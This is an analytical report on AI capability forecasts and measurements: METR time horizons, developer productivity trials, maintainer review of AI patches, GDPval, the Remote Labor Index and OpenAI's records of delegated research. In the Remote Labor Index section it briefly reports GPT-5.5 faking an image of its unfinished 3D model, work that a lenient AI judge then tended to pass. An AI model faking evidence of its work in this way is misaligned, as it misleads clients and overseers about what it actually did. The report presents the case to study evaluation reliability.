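The choice of tasks and starting date strongly affects the estimated growth rate, but every estimate that starts in 2023 or later gives a doubling time shorter than the original seven months. In early 2026 a LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

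### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasters have underestimated this measure too. When Ajeya Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case the recent faster pace continued. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

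When she abandoned that forecast in March, she guessed more than 100 hours. If a work week is about 40 hours, the November result is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between. But she may have overcorrected after one surprising model, as forecasters of FrontierMath did after o3.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the 80% horizon in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. By Todd's account, AI reached three hours in April. METR published the measurement, 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, on 8 May, before the survey closed. AI had passed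 the public's median forecast and was within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December implies that task length would double about every seven months. So the median expert was in effect extending the trend from 2019 to 2025, although METR had published a much faster recent trend less than three months earlier. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and thought in October that this forecast was on track.

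The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours in about October 2026. That date is an extrapolation, but if it is even roughly right, the experts' median forecast was years too late.

METR's early extrapolation may also prove too slow. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the 50% horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. From 40 hours in November 2026, two more doublings would bring it to about that length by around the middle of 2027.

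Some forecasts were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 reasonably compelling. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter noted that one curve in *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and the record in April 2026 was still only 1.5 hours. Forecasts of a sudden acceleration in 2025 were therefore too early, although anyone who still expected the old seven-month doubling in 2026 underestimated the pace of growth.

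### Whose hours they are

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. METR therefore advises people to think of its tasks as work for a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge. Anyone who takes "12 hours" to mean a day and a half of an experienced employee's work would overestimate the system's ability several times over. The ratios come from a few changes to one organisation's code, and they would presumably be smaller where background knowledge matters less.

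Many of the human times are also estimates. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set under timed conditions, and most of the times in the November set are estimated too. Even if every time were exact, the horizons of the best models would still be uncertain because there are so few long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed completely at too few of them to show where its success rate drops below 50%, which is why the interval around its estimate was so wide.

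*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons, treating the human completion times as uncertain. If METR's timings were systematically off by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or about 28. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some professionals cannot finish is harder than it looks from the successful times alone.

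The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon moves by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that varies with task length is more serious because it can change the growth rate. If experts' guesses for the longest tasks are twice the true times, while the timings for shorter tasks are right, one of the most recent doublings did not happen.

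A similar error may have affected Kwa and colleagues' attempt to repeat the analysis on SWE-bench Verified. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench task times were estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would take. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates are especially low for the easier tasks, which would make early models' horizons too short and overstate the growth since then. ErnestScribbler raises another possible error of this type, which cannot be checked with the public data. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short.

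### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks of the January set. They replaced the straight line with a curve f that can rise faster in some places than in others:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here p is the probability of success and α is the system's ability. The curve f, which is the same for every system, converts the time a task takes humans into a difficulty. In one version of the model, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty.

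The fitted curve is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. So a system needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that the bend did not come from fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on groups of related tasks that they had left out of the fitting. Their curve was more accurate than a straight line on all 12 measures, and most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

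GPT-4 and its immediate successors had horizons in that range, so METR's chart exaggerates how much AI improved across it. This is a weak defense of the forecasters whose predictions were too low in 2026, because they were predicting horizons of several hours, where each doubling means about the same increase in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, α, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore show how fast AI has improved at these tasks more reliably than it shows how many hours of work AI can do. The improvement matters more for judging forecasters, although the hours were what made the measure appealing.

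The curve could bend again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the January set. Cotra's reason is that large projects are often easier to divide. A programmer debugging one failing test cannot usefully share the work, because each step depends on the last. But a project that takes months often consists of many smaller pieces, which people can divide among themselves to finish faster. If AI agents could divide all large projects this way, a system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a project cleanly is itself a long and difficult task.

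METR tries to define a task so that the simplest cases of divisible work are excluded. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time. But most long projects are partly divisible, so a definition can't remove the difficulty of measuring their length. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need to complete it.

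*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader objection that no available measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Each additional hour of task length represents the same amount of human work but does not always require the same increase in ability. Time horizons are still easier to interpret than benchmark percentages, because a reader can look at an eight-hour task and judge whether completing it would be useful.

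### Messy work and judgment

Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a time horizon to measure what people think it measures. They assume that METR's tasks meet the first condition, which is that the tasks represent real work. They test only whether the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty, and whether equal jumps in time horizon mean the same thing. A time horizon is still a benchmark result, and expressing that result in units of time doesn't widen the range of tasks behind it. METR's main tasks are mostly self-contained software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

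Kwa and colleagues checked whether AI was improving more slowly on messier tasks. They rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

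If real work follows the same pattern, the gap between clean and messy tasks is only a delay. Suppose a system's horizon on messy work is a quarter of its horizon on clean work. Its messy horizon is then two doublings behind, or about seven months at the current rate. A forecaster who said that AI could not yet do the messy version of a task would be right only for a short time.

The evidence for this pattern is limited, because even the messiest of these tasks had automatic scoring. Real jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can check. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that progress might be much slower on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs. METR later found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that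 the recent acceleration on three measures is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and may not extend to other tasks.

METR has found similar exponential growth in horizons in several other fields, though at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The method does not work well in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's attempt to apply it to video understanding, where the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If task length is a poor guide to difficulty, an AI system could have a long horizon and still fail at many short tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from internal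 company figures that horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google are far below those extrapolated from METR's chart.

METR's November update includes tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results support the view that forecasters can underestimate AI on checkable work without underestimating it on everything else.

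But the models did improve at designing evaluations. A year earlier, models' designs had been "clearly below the bar", in METR's words, while Claude Opus 5.5 and other newer models reached "borderline above the bar". The number of useful designs stayed at zero. This resembles the argument, made about innovation in GPT-2 and its successors, that an ability can grow for years before it produces anything people notice. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't say how fast the ability is growing. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

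## Controlled studies of AI on real work

No program could have scored the evaluations that AI models designed, so METR's staff had to read them to find out that none was useful. Several studies cover more ordinary jobs. The researchers set the conditions but take the tasks from real work, and they either have people judge the result as an employer would or measure how long the work takes.

### A trial that contradicted the forecasts

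*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI made programmers faster. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task.

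On 136 tasks the developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. On the other 110 they had to work without generative AI. When they did use AI, it was mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor called Cursor. They recorded their own time, including the time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. The trial's main result is the percentage change in that time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

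Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for that. The result and the forecasts imply the following times for a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 73 minutes |
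| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

The outside experts knew the trial's design and could earn more by being accurate. These forecasts of a real-world effect were still far too high, whereas forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. The developers were still wrong about the effect after doing the work, so anyone who relied on users' reports in early 2025 would have made the same mistake.

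Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, so they needed less help. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and much of the context the AI needed was not written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also expected AI to save time, so they kept using it even when it didn't. Screen recordings show that they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

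Most of these conditions are specific to experts working on mature projects. Becker and colleagues warn that people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code might well have been faster with AI.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

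The design had stopped working because developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants were holding back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

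A trial can miss a large effect if developers leave out the few tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure no saving.

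The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant said they had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also thought it would be a mistake to cite the slowdown even three months later.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the second trial and finds speedups of 5% to 25% across different tasks and developers. Its overall estimate reaches 20% only under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

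METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. It has also gone back to asking people for their own estimates. In a May 2026 survey, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

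Those developers thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, but AI had actually raised it to 119%. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80). If people in the 2026 survey made an error of the same size, their reported threefold speedup would really be about twofold. Nobody has measured whether the error is still that large, but it would have to be twice as large, a factor of 3, to cancel the reported gain.

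### Code that passes the tests but not the review

AI code that works but needs rewriting saves a programmer little time. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on a small set of real software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of its proposed code changes and found none that a project could have accepted as is.

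Those were large changes, averaging over 500 lines. METR (2026) ran a bigger study of smaller changes. It hired four maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the review slightly easier for the AI.

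Maintainers do not always agree about which patches are good enough to accept, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with an approval rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions.

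Models sometimes improved in ways the approval rate did not show. Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more patches approved than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a forecaster watching only the approval rate would have seen almost no progress. But many of Opus 4's failures were working code of poor quality, whereas the older model's code had failed the tests.

Automatic tests can also reject valid fixes. OpenAI explains that this is partly because maintainers often write the tests after long discussions that the AI never sees. METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and found this problem in only one task. The lack of discussion matters more for the review itself, because a human developer can usually revise a patch after the maintainer comments, while the models had a single attempt. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

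The 24-point gap equals about 11 months of progress at the pace of 2025, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 26 points. METR also found some sign that approval rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. If so, approval rates would take about 18 months to rise 24 points, and the gap would keep growing in the meantime. This evidence is weak, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

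The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. For later models, the closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), it scores whether a maintainer would accept the code. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped write its criteria. At the benchmark's launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks.

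According to figures OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 scores 53.5% on a broader set of FrontierCode tasks. The same model scores 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Digital Applied (2026). Part of that difference comes from harder tasks and part from stricter standards, but the two scores alone do not show how much each contributes. GPT-6 Astra, released about three months after Fable 5, scored 53.3% on FrontierCode even when instructed to write clean, mergeable code. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, it scored 97.6%, compared with 87.8% for Fable 5. In this comparison, which covers only a short period, the best score for acceptable code did not improve, while the mathematics score rose.

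### Two tests of professional work

Programming is the work AI companies have tried hardest to automate. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 cover a much wider range of jobs, and their first results seemed to contradict each other.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of freelancers' past work, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the work, and what the professional delivered. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, worth $143,991 in total. Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

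*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations, such as accounting, law and film editing, that people do mostly on computers and that together account for a large share of US wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and at least three reviewers checked each task. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

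| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Projects freelancers had already completed | Tasks professionals wrote from their own work |
| Size | 240 projects | 1,320 tasks, with 220 used for the main results |
| Median time for a person | 11.5 hours | 5 hours (for the 220) |
| What the AI receives | Brief and input files | Detailed request and reference files |
| Judges know which work is the AI's | Yes | No, though style may reveal it |
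| Success | As good as the professional's, and acceptable to a client | As good as or better than the professional's |
| Credit for partial success | None in the main score | None in the main score |
| Best result in 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Best result in 2026 | 15.8% | About 74% |

Manus, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index in 2025, completed six of 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average. On GDPval, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat human professionals almost half the time.

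Different standards do not explain this difference. GPT-5 matched or beat the expert on about 39% of GDPval tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look again at the tasks it lost. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic, but most of the rest as usable though weaker than the expert's, and in 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's version. If usable work had counted as a success, GPT-5 would have scored about 82%:

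$$0.39 + 0.61 \times (1 - 0.29) \approx 0.82$$

The same model scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. A more lenient standard on GDPval would therefore have widened the gap between the two scores.

The kind of work explains more. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many freelance projects require a video, a 3D model or a design. In 2025, AI agents often failed at these projects in basic ways. Nearly 18% of their deliveries included corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. They did better on sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues also left out some work that AI does well, including server-side web programming, because evaluators could not easily judge it on the study's web platform.

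Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the conflicting results to both the content of the tasks and their context. GDPval's requests tell the model where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed to know. Few managers write instructions as complete as the originals. But freelance briefs are also fairly complete, since each comes from the person who did the job. Context therefore probably explains less of the difference than the content of the tasks does.

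### When a success rate starts to save time

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a professional would save by trying the AI first. The professional waits for the AI's work, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the work is not good enough. If M is the AI's time, R the time to review, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the AI's success rate, the expected time is

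$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

People took 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review the AI's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and succeeded 39% of the time. If a person reviewed every output and redid the tasks GPT-5 failed, each task would take about 360 minutes on average. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a person, but using it this way would make the person only 12% faster.

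AI saves time only if its success rate, w, is greater than (M + R)/H, which here is about 28%. GPT-4o, with a success rate of 12.5%, would have slowed professionals down, since they would have spent nearly two hours reviewing work they usually had to redo. A success rate of 74% would cut the time to about 218 minutes, if nothing else changed.

This is one possible explanation for why METR's developers were slower with AI in early 2025 and probably faster a year later. Once reliability crosses the threshold, a slowdown becomes a speedup, even if the AI improves only gradually. This may also explain why experts got the trial so wrong, since predicting the result required knowing how long checking takes and how often it leads to rework, as well as the benchmark scores. The calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that reviewers miss, which in some jobs would outweigh any time saved.

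### Whether the gap has narrowed

The best result on the Remote Labor Index jumped in July 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%. The 16.1% figure came from an incomplete run, which US export controls had interrupted after 218 projects, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects.

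The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models much more help. Each had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Some of the rise therefore reflects a better setup, although an employer could use it too.

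Human judges are still essential. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude, unfinished 3D model. An AI judge that cannot use the design software properly will miss this. Relying on the AI judge would have made progress on real work look two to three times greater than it was.

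The table below compares the growth of human-judged results with that of benchmark scores, again using log-odds.

| Benchmark | Earlier best | Later best | Rise in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% (end of 2025) | 95.0% (June 2026) | 0.27 |
| FrontierMath | 40.7% (end of 2025) | 94% (September 2026) | 0.37 |

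By this measure, AI has improved at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index about as fast as on SWE-bench Verified, and more slowly than on FrontierMath. The comparison is rough. The Remote Labor Index started from only six successes, so chance alone means the true rate of improvement could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.36. Leaked answers and flawed tasks have probably raised the later SWE-bench score, and corrections to FrontierMath may have raised its later score too.

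Scores on GDPval rose from 47.6% to about 74%, which also shows rapid progress. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra do not include GDPval, so they do not show whether this progress continued with that model.

In 2025, AI did much better on tests than on real work, and there is little sign in these figures that the gap has narrowed. But the odds of success on a freelance project rose about sevenfold in eight or nine months. If that rate continues, the best system would complete half the projects by early 2027, or between late 2026 and mid-2027 given the uncertainty in the rate. That would be about two years after the top score on SWE-bench Verified passed 50%, which happened around the end of 2024.

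Sceptics who said in 2025 that AI could not do most freelance projects were right, and it still cannot. But a delay of two years does not support the claim that AI would improve slowly at such work. Those who expected the success rate to stay near 2.5% for years have already been proved wrong, on a measure much closer to real work than the benchmarks sceptics usually criticise.

The delay may also be very different for other work. On the Remote Labor Index, unlike on METR's software tasks, projects that take people longer are no harder for AI, so time horizons would not predict which projects it can do. Models that finish in minutes coding that would take a person hours still fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both the Remote Labor Index and GDPval to go along with real usefulness, but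 they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over whole jobs. Both benchmarks leave out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues, so neither measures how far behind AI is at that work.

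## What records from deployed systems show

Benchmarks of professional work use tasks selected and written up in advance. Companies whose staff use AI agents every day have records of messier work, including requests that are vague, change halfway through or turn out to be impossible. A company can use these records to estimate a field success rate, the share of tasks delegated to an AI system in real work that the system completes without human help.

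The companies that build the systems publish the most detailed records. Their researchers can use new models before the public can and spend heavily on them, so old software and tight budgets are unlikely to explain the failures in these records.

### OpenAI's record of delegated research

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a report on how its researchers use coding agents, models that can edit files, run commands and work for long periods on their own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human intervention.

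| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had described an earlier version of its method in September, in a report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified researchers' tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. It measured difficulty by estimating how long a person would take to do each task.

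Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can distort the success rate a lot. Suppose a quarter of tasks have unclear outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest. The success rate over all tasks could then be from about 35%, if every unclear task failed, to about 60%, if every one succeeded.

Counting only the tasks that agents complete without help also makes them look less useful than they are. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction may still save a researcher most of a day, but the table does not count its task as a success.

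In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those conditions matter because a month later, agents working without help finished only about a third of the tasks that take four to eight hours.

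### Better agents or easier requests

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from March to October can't be attributed to ability alone. The more success varies between kinds of work, the more such a change could affect the overall rate. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users.

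A shift between those two jobs could imitate nearly the whole improvement. If researchers delegated nothing but inference code, the overall success rate would be 25%. If monitoring then grew to 39% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 46% with no improvement in the agents:

$$0.61 \times 25\% + 0.39 \times 79\% \approx 46\%$$

The real shift was surely less extreme, but part of it was in this direction. According to OpenAI's September report, research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agents' work in January. That category kept growing, but technical help and the monitoring of runs also grew notably. Researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which should have lowered the success rate. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person removes some of the effect of this delegation, but not the effect of changes in the kind of work.

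The behaviour of OpenAI's staff is some evidence that the agents really improved. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical questions, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Researchers with a broken experiment have little reason to stop asking colleagues unless they get good enough answers elsewhere.

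The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They attributed the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development to people, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep an edge in ideas.

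### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

According to Google's October 2026 safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, but it was automating some components while people remained involved.

Naam combined data from Google and OpenAI to estimate each company's 80% horizon on real research tasks, then compared these estimates with three horizons based on benchmarks or forecasts.

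| 80% horizon compared with the field | Multiple of OpenAI's | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from benchmark scores, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate from benchmark scores, for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The benchmark estimates convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. The best model on 1 September has an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies field horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

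OpenAI's published success rates make the 12 minutes plausible. We can treat the two groups of tasks as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and draw METR's type of curve through the October results. In log-odds these are

$$\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} \approx -0.16, \qquad \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx -0.62$$

so the log-odds fall by 0.46 each time the task length doubles. The curve gives 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure.

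The 26.7-hour figure is more doubtful. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was 3 hours 6 minutes. Doubling every 3.6 months, the pace in METR's November update, would have raised it to six to seven hours by September. That is about 32 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the ratio of 33 describes the gap better than 133 does.

Naam does not blame the forecasters or the benchmark builders, since neither group had such field data. Naam attributes part of the gap to the builders' preference for verifiable tasks.

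### Three objections

Naam lists three replies from critics: the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible.

The choice of index affects the size of the gap but cannot remove it, because METR's measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes does not depend on the index and is still about 15 times OpenAI's field horizon.

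Anthropic's models may well do better than OpenAI's in deployment. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But converting a success rate into a time horizon requires knowing how long the tasks take people, and Naam says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Even a lead for Anthropic would not explain the gap between OpenAI's results in tests and in deployment, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks in METR's tests that take a person about a week.

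The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher might ask for a fix to a bug that doesn't exist, or for a result that the data can't support, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such requests. If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can reach only 80% on tasks of any length. The table shows OpenAI's October horizons recalculated, assuming that the same share of tasks was impossible at every length.

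| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

Even if 30% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be only about a fifth of the six to seven hours that METR's trend suggests. That share is too high for monitoring tasks, at least, since agents succeeded at 79% of them. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of Naam's ratio, but probably not for most of the failures on tasks that take several hours.

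### Why the two horizons can both be right

METR's times are mostly for newcomers to the code, and newcomers took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers on METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the company's systems, a three-hour task in OpenAI's records might take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours. Correcting for this would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7. The correction is speculative, partly because OpenAI's reference person may be less experienced than a maintainer.

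Instructions can also be less complete in deployment. A METR task tells the agent what result to produce and supplies the files. A researcher may ask an agent to find out why last night's training run crashed, without mentioning that a colleague changed the data on Tuesday. An agent that fails because it lacks that fact might have succeeded if the request had included it. The failure still matters to the researcher, who did not know which facts the agent would need.

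People also choose what to delegate, and this can bias the success rate in either direction. A researcher may do a clear ten-minute job personally because explaining it would take just as long, and delegate only puzzling short jobs. That would make agents look worse at short tasks than they are. Researchers may also keep important work they don't trust agents to do, which would make agents look better than they are.

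Success means different things in the two settings. In most of METR's tests, a program checks whether the final result is correct. In OpenAI's records, another AI agent judges the outcome. A researcher who steps in to save time may also prevent an unassisted success that would have come an hour later.

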